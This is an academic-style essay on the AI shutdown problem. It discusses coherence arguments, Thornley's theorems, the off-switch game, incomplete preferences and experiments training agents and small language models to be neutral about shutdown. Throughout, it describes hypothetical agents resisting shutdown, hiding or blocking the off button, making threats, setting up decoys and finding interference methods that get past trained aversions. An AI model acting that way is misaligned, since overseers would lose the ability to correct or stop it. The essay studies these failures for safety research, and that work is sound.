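Carey and Everitt also found that obedience isn't enough to keep people in control. An agent can obey every shutdown order and still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that nobody is willing to give the order. They propose maximising the agent's task score subject to three constraints: the agent obeys, people ask for shutdown whenever they need it, and shutting the agent down at any point does no harm. An agent that met these constraints would be safe in their model. But two of the constraints refer to what is good for the person in charge. A developer who could specify that exactly could tell the agent to pursue it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

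For any given problem, the correction in utility indifference is a fixed number for each first action, so the corrected agent still maximises expected utility. It has the same kind of preferences over lotteries as an agent that would resist shutdown, but it won't sacrifice any of its task to stop the shutdown button from being pressed. The motive to resist shutdown therefore depends on the agent's utility function, even if most utility functions produce it, as defenders of the argument believe.

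### An agent without a utility function

An agent can have a motive to avoid shutdown without maximising expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved this in *The shutdown problem* (2024) for a simple situation in which an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent's choice affects only the chance of a press, so interfering uses up no resources.

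His First Theorem has six conditions.

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- The agent uses backward induction, looking at least one step ahead.
- The agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to prevent a press, tried to cause one or left the button alone. Thornley calls this "Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation".
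- The agent doesn't mind if probability moves from one prospect to another that it considers equally good.
- The agent's preferences are transitive.
- The agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first, with the second as the alternative, to a lower chance.

According to the theorem, an agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects with one.

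Suppose there is a 50% chance that the shutdown button is pressed if the agent leaves it alone, and a 10% chance if the agent tries to prevent a press. Under the third condition, the agent values carrying on equally whether or not it interfered, and likewise for shutdown. The two options therefore differ only in how likely each outcome is. An agent that prefers carrying on to being shut down would rather have a 90% chance of carrying on than a 50% chance, so it interferes.

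These conditions don't include completeness or continuity, and include only a weakened form of independence, so doubts about whether money pumps establish every VNM axiom don't remove the motive. The theorem applies only to agents that have a preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference, though that theorem does assume completeness.

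In practice, interference usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its task, so an agent might decide that it isn't worth it. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would sacrifice to interfere.

A hypothetical agent has two hours to discover facts. It prefers finding four facts in the first hour and eight in the second to finding five and then six. It also prefers five and then six to six and then three. The agent is somewhat patient, since it will accept fewer facts now for enough extra facts later. It must now compare finding five and then six with finding five and being shut down before the second hour.

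If the agent likes carrying on at least as much as being shut down, it must prefer finding four facts in the first hour and eight in the second to finding five in the first and then being shut down. It would therefore give up one fact in the first hour to stay on for the second. If it likes being shut down at least as much as carrying on, it must prefer finding five facts and then being shut down to finding six and then three, so it would give up one fact in the first hour to be shut down.

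Completeness guarantees that at least one of these cases applies, and transitivity connects the comparisons. The theorem also assumes that preferences don't depend on which other options are available. Finally, it assumes that the agent is indifferent between two histories if shutdown comes at the same time in both and the agent achieves its goals to the same extent at every step in both. Under these assumptions, a patient agent will in some cases accept a loss now to prevent or cause a shutdown later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss.

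The loss can be large. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and it regards a step without discoveries as no better or worse than being off. It would give up all 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

The theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to interfere, but every available way of interfering may require giving up more. Thornley considers making agents impatient, so that they would give up less to interfere. But impatient agents are also less useful, because most worthwhile projects require some sacrifice early on. Developers would have to ensure that interfering always required a larger sacrifice than the agent was willing to make, which is hard if the agent is better than they are at finding methods that require little sacrifice.

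### Caring about how the agent treats the button

Most of the First Theorem's conditions concern how an agent's preferences relate to one another, but Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation restricts what the agent can care about. Suppose that in one history the robot tidying the living room hides its remote control under a cushion, and in another it leaves the remote on the table. The owner doesn't want to switch the robot off that afternoon in either history, and everything else is the same. The condition requires the robot to consider the two histories equally good. This rules out caring about the attempt itself, although the robot can still care a great deal about whether the owner switches it off.

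The condition therefore rules out an agent that would object to hiding the remote because it thinks that would be a wrong way to treat its owner, even though such an agent can be coherent. Thornley's lotteries are over whole histories, including the agent's own actions, so his framework allows this agent until he adds the condition.

An agent that prefers to stay on can still leave the button alone if it also cares about how it treats the button. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to it and shutdown is worth 0. With the same chances as before, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5, and preventing a press has 9. If the agent also counts interference as a loss of 5, whatever happens afterwards, preventing a press has an expected utility of only 4, so it leaves the button alone.

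Thornley regards this as a natural way to escape the theorem, but he doubts that developers could rely on it, partly because an aversion to interfering might be too narrow. Developers could reward an agent for not physically blocking the button when it had the chance, and after enough training it would reliably let people reach the button. But the agent could interfere in many other ways, such as hiding behaviour that people wouldn't like, making threats or promises, or setting up a decoy button. Even if developers trained against each of these, the agent might learn a list of forbidden methods instead of a general aversion. Thornley thought nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell which it had learned. The Third Theorem makes the worry worse, since a patient agent might put a lot of effort into finding a method that isn't on the list.

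The aversion might also be too weak. In the example above, a loss of 5 is enough to stop the agent interfering when carrying on is worth 10. If a later opportunity makes carrying on worth 1,000, leaving the button alone is worth 500 and preventing a press is worth 895. An aversion that worked throughout training could fail the first time the stakes were much higher.

Giving the agent an enormous aversion to interfering would help with this, but the agent might then spend its time making sure that nothing it did could count as interference. Soares and colleagues similarly warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

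These are reasons to doubt that developers could be confident in a trained aversion. They don't show that the training would fail, or that agents will by default be indifferent to how they treat the button.

### What a shutdown request changes

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad accepts most of the First Theorem's conditions for the sake of argument, but he thinks it matters that nobody in its setting has yet asked the agent to shut down. The agent is deciding what to do about a button that people might press. Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a person can ask it to shut down. His question is narrower than Thornley's because he is interested in cases where the agent would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

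An urgent request to stop can change what the agent believes, because it is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, perhaps harm the agent hadn't considered. An agent that wanted to avoid the harm might then prefer shutdown, even if it had no objection to interfering with buttons as such. The third condition of the First Theorem could still hold, but the agent would now have a reason to cause its own shutdown rather than prevent it, which is the other possibility in the theorem's conclusion.

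The off-switch game is a simple model of how this could work. A robot has a plan and estimates a 60% chance that it is worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the person knows whether the plan is good and will stop it only if it is bad. If the robot maximizes expected value to the person, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore waits, because waiting lets it benefit from the person's knowledge of whether the plan is good.

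This depends on what the robot wants. Suppose instead that it wants to collect coins, and that the plan will get it 10 coins whether or not it is good for the person. Waiting is then worth 6 coins on average and acting at once is worth 10, so it acts. It may learn just as much from a request to stop about whether the plan is good for the person, but that doesn't change how many coins the plan will get it.

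Even a robot that wants what is good for the person may not wait. If it is 90% sure that the plan is good, and it knows that the person mistakenly stops half of all good plans, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 4.5. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more general reasons an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* extends the model to cases where the AI has information that people lack, and finds that an AI helping perfectly rational people will sometimes avoid shutdown. So Thorstad's point about beliefs applies only to an agent that cares about what it can learn from the request and thinks the person is likely enough to be right.

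His other point holds even if the person is wrong. Once someone has made a request, all the histories that the agent compares contain it. An agent might care very much about whether it tried to prevent a button press after someone had asked it to shut down, even if it wouldn't care when nobody had asked, because interfering after a request defies a person's express wishes. If the agent cares about respecting those wishes, it breaks Thornley's third condition, and the First Theorem no longer applies to it. Such an agent could comply with a request that it thought was a mistake, just as Thorstad's dog drops its find without being persuaded that it was bad to eat.

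This works best once the request has arrived. An agent that expected a request could hide the button before there was one to defy. To rule this out, its respect for people's wishes has to extend to wishes they haven't yet expressed. That isn't much to ask of a considerate person, who wouldn't lock out an approaching visitor just because the visitor hadn't yet asked to come in. But it is more than the dog needs, and closer to the general aversion that Thornley doubts developers could verify.

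Thorstad replies that developers would need to train a special aversion to button manipulation only if agents were otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want, but an agent that often fails to do so could still care enough to stop when someone emphatically warns it of a catastrophe. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which isn't fully obedient but which he doesn't fear will eat him. He argues that the theorems don't establish a serious risk of catastrophe unless someone also shows that agents will be badly confused about what people want or largely unconcerned about it.

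Thornley and Thorstad are asking partly different questions. Thornley wants an assurance that powerful agents won't interfere with the shutdown button, so it isn't enough that they will plausibly care about people's wishes. Thorstad wants a reason to expect catastrophic resistance, which the lack of such an assurance doesn't give him. Both questions depend on what agents come to care about and how strongly.

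## Preferences with gaps: avoiding money pumps without a utility function

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they don't apply as they stand to an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent isn't an expected-utility maximiser, so Premise 1 needs a separate argument that it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

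### Gaps and indifference

The student with a preferential gap between law and music prefers the law job at full salary to the same job at $100 less, but she is torn between music and either version of the job. If being torn meant valuing the options equally, both versions of the job would be equal to music and therefore to each other, and she wouldn't care about the $100.

A large enough raise might still settle her choice, since a gap doesn't have to extend to every possible salary.

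### A pump for the torn student

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump that targets preferential gaps. In our version, the student starts with the law job and knows that she will get two offers.

1. She can swap the law job for a place at a music college.
2. If she accepts, she can then swap the place for the same law job at $100 less.

She doesn't prefer the law job to music, so she might accept the first offer. She doesn't prefer music to the worse-paid law job, so she might accept the second. She would then have the law job at $100 less, when she could have kept it at full salary.

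The diner with circular preferences had to lose his penny because his preferences settled every choice, but the student's preferences leave both of her choices open, so she can decline one of the offers. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley, writing as EJT, proposed a rule that ensures she does: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once she has given up the law job at full salary, she can't accept it at $100 less, so she sticks with music.

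Thornley also proved that this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose between B and C later, and that it prefers B to C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by excluding B, which happens only if B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is then worse than A as well, and the agent wouldn't have turned down A if both later options were worse.

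This makes the rule easier to defend than resolute choice. The student who sticks with music isn't turning down anything she prefers, whereas a resolute chooser with Allais preferences turns down a sure million that it would rather take, which Gustafsson calls irrational.

The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested a different rule, to trade only for something you prefer to what you have. The student would then keep the law job from the start. Thornley points out that this rule fails if the second offer is the law job at $100 more, because she would miss the raise by refusing the first swap. His own rule seems to need an addition to handle this case, since she hasn't yet turned anything down when she decides to keep her job. She could also rule out, before she begins, any plan with a worse outcome than another plan available to her.

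### What Gustafsson's pump for completeness assumes

Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which the agent has no acceptable way to avoid the loss. As Thornley reconstructs the argument, the student can't be irrational to accept the worse-paid job at the second offer, because the only alternative is music and she doesn't prefer music. But accepting both offers is irrational, because she ends up worse off than she had to be. If an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, her mistake must have been accepting the first offer. Gustafsson concludes that an agent must keep what it has rather than move on to a choice between a worse version of it and an option it can't rank against either version. He then builds a pump that exploits agents who obey this requirement.

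The argument relies on the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. Hammond used a similar condition to derive the independence axiom. If the premise is right, the full-salary job no longer matters once the student has given it up.

Thornley notes that a prediction about AI needs a different assumption, which is that a capable agent's choices won't depend on what it has already turned down. An agent that follows his rule is a counterexample. It has to remember the options it rejected, which isn't hard for software, and it avoids the loss without acting against any preference.

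Wentworth and Lorell also worry, in "Why Not Subagents?", that such rules may make an agent act as if its preferences were complete. Once the student has given up the full-salary job, she will always refuse the worse-paid one, just like someone who prefers music. Anyone who met her at that point would see no sign of a gap. But no utility function fits everything she might have done from the start. She might have chosen either law or music, and a $100 raise wouldn't have changed that, yet she would always take the raise when choosing between two law jobs.

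### Are there any coherence theorems?

Thornley's title refers to a claim he found in many papers and posts on AI safety, that certain theorems prove an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. He went through the theorems people usually cite and concluded that none of them proves this.

Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences, but like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, it doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a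 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities and, in Thornley's view, overlooked completeness. Ruling out circular preferences isn't enough, because the student's preferences aren't circular.

One commenter replied that the title was wrong because the theorems are real and concern coherence. By Thornley's standard, the commenter argued, one could deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting just because someone doubts their assumptions. Thornley answered that by "coherence theorem" he meant a theorem that would prove premise 1. He agrees that coherence theorems exist if the term covers any theorem that derives a property of agents from some principles. Premise 1 is unproved on either definition, so this part of the dispute is only about what "coherence theorem" means.

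The same commenter also objected, more substantially, that an extremely powerful AI could satisfy the axioms in every case except one that never comes up. It would technically have no utility function, but this would hardly matter. Thornley replied that he was denying even the weak claim that every such agent would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. That is a fair defence of his claim about premise 1, but it leaves open whether capable agents will have gaps in their preferences anywhere important. When the commenter asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, Thornley said he was working on it.

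A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023), gives a counterexample to premise 1 that doesn't need gaps. A player can refuse to play and get nothing, or name a whole number. The player loses something if it matches a hidden number and wins something otherwise. Refusing isn't dominated, because any number the player names could be the hidden one. But an expected-utility maximiser would never refuse. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1,000. There are infinitely many numbers, and the player's probabilities for them can't add up to more than 1, so some number must have a probability below 1 in 1,001. Naming that number has a positive expected utility. The same argument works for any loss with finite utility.

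This counterexample requires infinitely many numbers. With only ten, a maximiser could refuse if the loss were bad enough. The post leaves open whether a suitable theorem holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

A commenter on that post illustrated a limit of Thornley's rule with a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, and stays single because the rule forbids her to accept any of them. If she has a preferential gap between being single and each possible marriage, she hasn't pursued a dominated strategy, but she may still have missed out on a lot. Avoiding dominated strategies is a weak standard for an agent with many gaps, because such an agent has fewer preferences by which it could count as worse off. If she would rather marry one of the later suitors than stay single, the rule makes her act against her preferences. Thornley's proof doesn't cover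 that case because it assumes she knew in advance which suitors would come.

### Why gaps matter for shutdown

Thornley's Second Theorem explains why an agent with gaps might be safer. It concerns agents whose preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer. If such an agent has no preference between two options, it must be indifferent between them, so any improvement to one makes the agent prefer that option, and any worsening makes the agent prefer the other.

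Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short history or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short history with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short history with five facts and a long one with three, it must prefer a long one with four facts to the short one, and the short one to a long one with two. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short history and at most one long history, so it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In at least 30 pairs it prefers one history to the other, and under the conditions of the First Theorem it will try to prevent or cause a button press to get the one it prefers.

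If developers made the agent care less about how many facts it found, it would have fewer of these preferences, but it would also be less useful. An agent whose preferences have gaps can have no preference in any of the 36 pairs and still prefer more facts to fewer at each length.

Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of equal length. Given a choice between histories of different lengths, such an agent would pick a length at random and then do as well as it could in the time it had. It has to keep lacking a preference between them even when one of the histories is improved. If finding one more fact in the longer history made the agent choose that history every time, the agent would have a preference between histories of different lengths.

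In practice, an agent rarely chooses directly how long it runs, but its actions can make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, an agent with equal-length preferences will also be neutral: it will never give anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Suppose two lotteries give nonzero probability to the same lengths, and the first is at least as good as the second at every length and better at one. A neutral agent reliably chooses the first, however likely each lottery makes each length.

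Suppose an AI is writing a speech that will get a score out of ten, and the AI can spend time making an early shutdown less likely.

| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 |
| Influence shutdown | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximised its expected score would influence shutdown. A neutral agent wouldn't, because it would lose a point by doing so whether shutdown came early or late. In the model from the previous section, the range of safe values for shutdown shrank as the agent lost less by interfering. Any loss at each length, however small, is enough to stop a neutral agent from interfering. But neutrality doesn't rule out interference that involves no loss.

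Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps could complicate this. Suppose an agent passes up a chance to find five facts before an early shutdown, and must then choose between finding four facts before the same shutdown and postponing the shutdown. The rule excludes the four facts because they are worse than the five the agent passed up, so the agent reliably postpones. Over the whole sequence it has no preference for a longer history, since it could just as easily have taken the five facts at the start, but at the second step it acts like an agent that wants to stay on.

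### Training agents not to care about length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to reward agents for having these preferences and tried it on simple agents in gridworlds. A gridworld is a small grid that the agent moves around, here collecting coins before it shuts down. Stepping on a certain square delays the shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times, and on run *i* it gets the following reward for coins worth *c*:

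λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a history of the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, *n* is how often it has already chosen that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. (We leave out a discount for coins collected later in a run.)

Suppose the agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the early shutdown, or one worth 4 if it delays. Dividing by *m* makes either coin worth 1, so the bigger coin is no reason to delay. Let λ be 0.9, and suppose the agent has chosen the short history four times in a row. Choosing it a fifth time would earn 0.9² = 0.81, while choosing the long one would earn 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent therefore gains by evening out its choices. It can't tell the runs apart, so it can't alternate, and it does best by choosing at random.

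Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used this reward and two standard learning algorithms to train neural networks, then tested them on grids they hadn't seen. The neutrality score runs from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing two lengths equally often. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, and those with the new reward scored about 0.75 and 0.77. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75, so these agents were far from choosing the two lengths equally often.

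Cullen and colleagues measured an agent's usefulness as the share of available coins it collected, given the length it chose. The new agents scored 11% higher than the ordinary ones with one algorithm and 18% higher with the other. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the new agents from fitting those grids too closely.

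An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt described a task and offered a better and a worse result for both a short and a long history. On new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long history fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models almost always chose the better result for the length they picked.

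The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts like the speech example, in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. The training prompts had included no choices between probabilities.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Share of prompts where influencing was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
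| Qwen | 62.0% → 29.7% | 59.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama | 41.8% → 22.7% | 53.0% → 0.0% |

A neutral agent would never influence shutdown in these cases, so an average of 23% or 30% is still far from neutral. The last column looks better because it counts only whether a model leaned towards influencing shutdown, not how often it would do so. In control tests, Qwen mostly behaved as intended. It favoured influencing shutdown when that raised the score at each length, and was nearly indifferent when that did not lower the score. Llama was reluctant to influence shutdown even when that raised its score at every length, so it may partly have learned to avoid that kind of answer.

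These were small models answering written questions, and none faced a real shutdown. The researchers plan to test agents that carry out tasks on computers. They also want to check Thornley's hypothesis that equal-length preferences are easier to train reliably than full agreement with human values. Developers can see the length of the history an agent chose, so they can reward it accurately. Recognising every form of interference with a shutdown button is much harder, which was one reason Thornley doubted that developers could rely on a trained aversion to it.

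### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up whatever it could have gained by staying on. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins before an early shutdown, or 100 if it delays. An ordinary agent delays and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent delays half the time and collects 51 on average, and it would still delay only half the time if delaying were worth a million coins. Both agents get the maximum usefulness score on Cullen and colleagues' measure, because each collects every coin available before the shutdown time it chose.

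Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. But the tax-dodger is making a mistake because he wants to stay out of jail, whereas a neutral agent doesn't want a longer history. It therefore makes no mistake by its own preferences, although whoever wanted the coins is worse off.

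Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They didn't count coins alone because an agent would have to prefer the longer history to do well by that count, and they want to avoid that kind of preference. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but the researchers haven't tested this yet.

Neutrality probably reduces an agent's usefulness only slightly when people decide how long it runs, since the agent can then put all its effort into the task. The loss is harder to avoid when staying on is part of the job. A delivery robot, for example, has to stop to charge its battery. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, and charging means fewer deliveries however long the robot ends up running, a neutral robot won't charge. Its developers would have to treat flat batteries differently from shutdowns,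 or have somebody else charge the robot.

### Putting the shutdown order first

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also recommend giving up completeness, but the incomplete preferences in their model belong to people. They extend the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a person overrule it. Suppose the person cares about both cost and fairness, and has to say whether a cheaper option is better or worse than a fairer one. If she isn't allowed to call them incomparable, she may contradict herself by weighing cost and fairness differently from one day to the next. The robot will then treat her as prone to mistakes, and if it is also certain about what she wants, it will never defer to her. They show that if she can decline to rank the options and is otherwise rational, no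 action is better for the robot than deferring. Benavoli and colleagues think the usual way of training language models is flawed because it makes people pick the better of two answers.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose changing the robot's own preferences so that they give up continuity rather than completeness. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying an order to shut down or carry on, and 10 for each task it completes. It will disobey an order to shut down if that lets it complete eleven more tasks. An infinite bonus would fix this, but infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. They instead have the robot compare options the way a dictionary orders words. It looks first at whether it obeys, and considers its tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh obedience, but the robot still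 prefers better work to worse.

These preferences are complete, but they violate continuity, because the robot won't accept any risk of disobedience for the sake of its tasks. It resembles the person who won't risk death for a second candy bar. Gustafsson could make that person pay for tiny reductions in risk, but couldn't lead them into a dominated strategy.

Absolute priorities can stop an agent from acting when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues accept that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since any trip could end in a fatal accident. They think an order to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this problem. But in their model, the robot can't affect which order it gets. If it could, obeying either order would score equally well on obedience, so the robot would prefer the order that let it do its tasks better. It would then have a reason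 to keep people from ordering it to shut down whenever it could do better work by carrying on.

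## The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

Preferential gaps cast doubt on premise 1, the claim that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection in 2018 that applies even if premise 1 is true. He argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so learning that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't tell us what it will do.

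### Shah's construction

An agent's policy gives its next action for every history it might have had so far. Take any policy and define a utility function over complete histories:

u(h) = 1 if the agent follows the policy at every step of h, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows a given policy, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to score 1, because the policy has an action for anything the agent might observe. An agent that might depart from the policy has some chance of scoring 0, so its expected utility is below 1. The policy therefore maximises expected utility. This holds for any policy, whatever the agent believes about the world.

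It matters that a single departure from the policy brings the score for the whole history down to 0. Suppose instead that the agent got a point for each step at which it followed its policy. Imagine a robot whose policy is to switch off at any step when an order to do so arrives, and to tidy otherwise. In a run of up to ten steps, the order arrives once, at step three. If the robot obeys, it scores 3. If it ignores the order, it loses the point for step three but can score 9 by tidying at the other nine steps. The robot would therefore get a higher score by ignoring the order, even though its policy is to obey.

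The construction needs a small change for policies that choose at random. Suppose a robot picks at random whether to tidy the kitchen or the living room first. If we assign utility 1 to every history in which it starts with either room, and 0 to the rest, the robot's policy scores 1, but so does always starting with the kitchen. We can't make the random policy the only best one, because its expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the options it chooses between, and an average can't exceed the highest of them. But if the robot decides by flipping a coin, we can count the result as something it observes. Its policy is then to do what the coin indicates, which isn't random, so the original construction applies.

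A utility function over histories can fit all the choices that the student torn between law and music might make, although no utility function over jobs can. Choosing the law job over music is a different history from choosing it over the same law job at $100 less, so the two can have different utilities.

### Three agents

A robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect expected-utility maximiser under Shah's function, which gives 1 to the histories in which it twitches just as its policy dictates. It has no reason to guard its power supply, because if someone unplugs it, it has still made every movement its policy called for. A robot whose utility rose with each twitch would be more worrying, because unplugging it would prevent further twitches.

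A robot might tidy the living room, leave its off switch alone, and shut down whenever its owner tells it to. Shah's function assigns 1 to the histories in which it does all of this. Blocking the switch would lower the score to 0, so the robot has no motive to block it. The policy has to cover the switch as well as the orders, because a function that assigned 1 to every history without a disobeyed order would also assign 1 to those in which the robot stopped its owner from giving any.

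The obedient robot is coherent and has no motive to resist shutdown, so coherence doesn't entail resistance. Resistance may still be likely, and Shah doesn't deny this. In a comment on *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), an essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, he accepts that the argument works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are fairly simple. But he rejects the idea that we can conclude from principles of rationality that a superintelligent agent must care about anything. He thinks it probably will, but that this depends on how people build it.

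Shah's construction also doesn't help developers build an obedient robot. A developer would have to know what the robot should do in every possible history to write down the utility function, and a developer who knew that could program the behaviour directly.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller cares only about its location and its money, it has wasted $150. But it may prefer histories that include the round trip, in which case the money was not wasted. Someone who buys a ticket for a Ferris wheel also pays to end up where she started, and nobody thinks the operator has exploited her.

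A money pump is a problem for an agent only if the agent thinks it ended up with something worse than it started with. If outcomes can include the trades themselves, the diner who pays a penny and gets his mushroom slice back may like histories with a lot of swapping.

The argument for shutdown resistance therefore faces a dilemma. If outcomes are histories, step 3 is true of every agent, however it behaves, so it can't support a prediction about shutdown. If outcomes are world-states, step 3 does rule out some behaviour, but only because the argument already assumes premise 4. No money pump argument has shown that an agent's utility must attach to world-states.

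### How finely to describe outcomes

Defining utility over world-states also has problems, because some ordinary goals concern a history. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment may not show whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be fake.

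Ngo also points out that the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because it is slightly older and remembers the trip. If every detail counts, the traveller hasn't gone round in a circle, and no series of choices can be incoherent even when outcomes are world-states. We usually ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, although they now remember refusing. But the VNM axioms don't specify which details to ignore.

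Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, yet they seem reasonable. We can remove the circle by splitting "staying at home" into two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks staying at home without being cowardly first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and, last, the cowardly way of staying at home.

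But we can redescribe anyone's options this way. Filipović's other example is Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pair. We can split his Fiat shares into two options, ranking "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" first and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" last. If we can do this for every set of circular preferences, transitivity no longer rules anything out.

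Redescribing outcomes can also make apparent violations of the independence axiom consistent with it. The agent with Allais preferences prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1, $1 million 0.8, and nothing 0, but getting nothing after turning down a sure million counts as a separate outcome with a utility of −2 because of the regret. In the first choice, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, which is less than the sure million's 0.8. In the second, the chance of $5 million has an expected utility of 0.45 and the chance of $1 million 0.4, so the agent maximises expected utility in both choices.

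In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) object that such redescriptions are incomplete. Someone who takes the sure million and learns that the gamble would have paid $5 million may feel regret too. In our example, if this regret lowers utility by 0.12, the sure million is worth only 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.692, and the agent should gamble. When Baccelli and Mongin replaced informal talk of regret with worked-out theories of regret and disappointment, they found that they could keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

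One fair limit on redescription is that if a detail counts in one choice, it must count in every choice where it applies. This makes redescription harder, but it doesn't determine which details may count.

Broome proposed that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be a good enough reason to distinguish outcomes, while Herb's feelings about pairs of car makers presumably aren't. However, applying this limit requires a theory of which preferences are reasonable, and we were supposed to be able to use the axioms without one.

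The philosopher James Dreier would let the agent's own preferences decide, including preferences about choices it could never face. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the alternative is Rome", because if mountaineering is on offer, the alternative isn't Rome. But he can imagine how he would feel about staying at home if it weren't cowardly. His preferences are transitive if he would prefer that to mountaineering, and circular if he wouldn't. Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too, if he feels strongly enough about his pairs. Filipović concludes that limits based on the agent's own interests permit too much, while limits imposed from outside depend on a further theory of what agents should care about.

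Broome and Dreier weren't writing about shutdown, but their limits would affect the three agents differently. Broome's limit would probably stop us from distinguishing histories by their exact pattern of twitches. But if avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason for a preference, respecting an owner's wishes surely is too. On Dreier's view, the obedient history counts as a separate outcome if the robot really cares about obeying.

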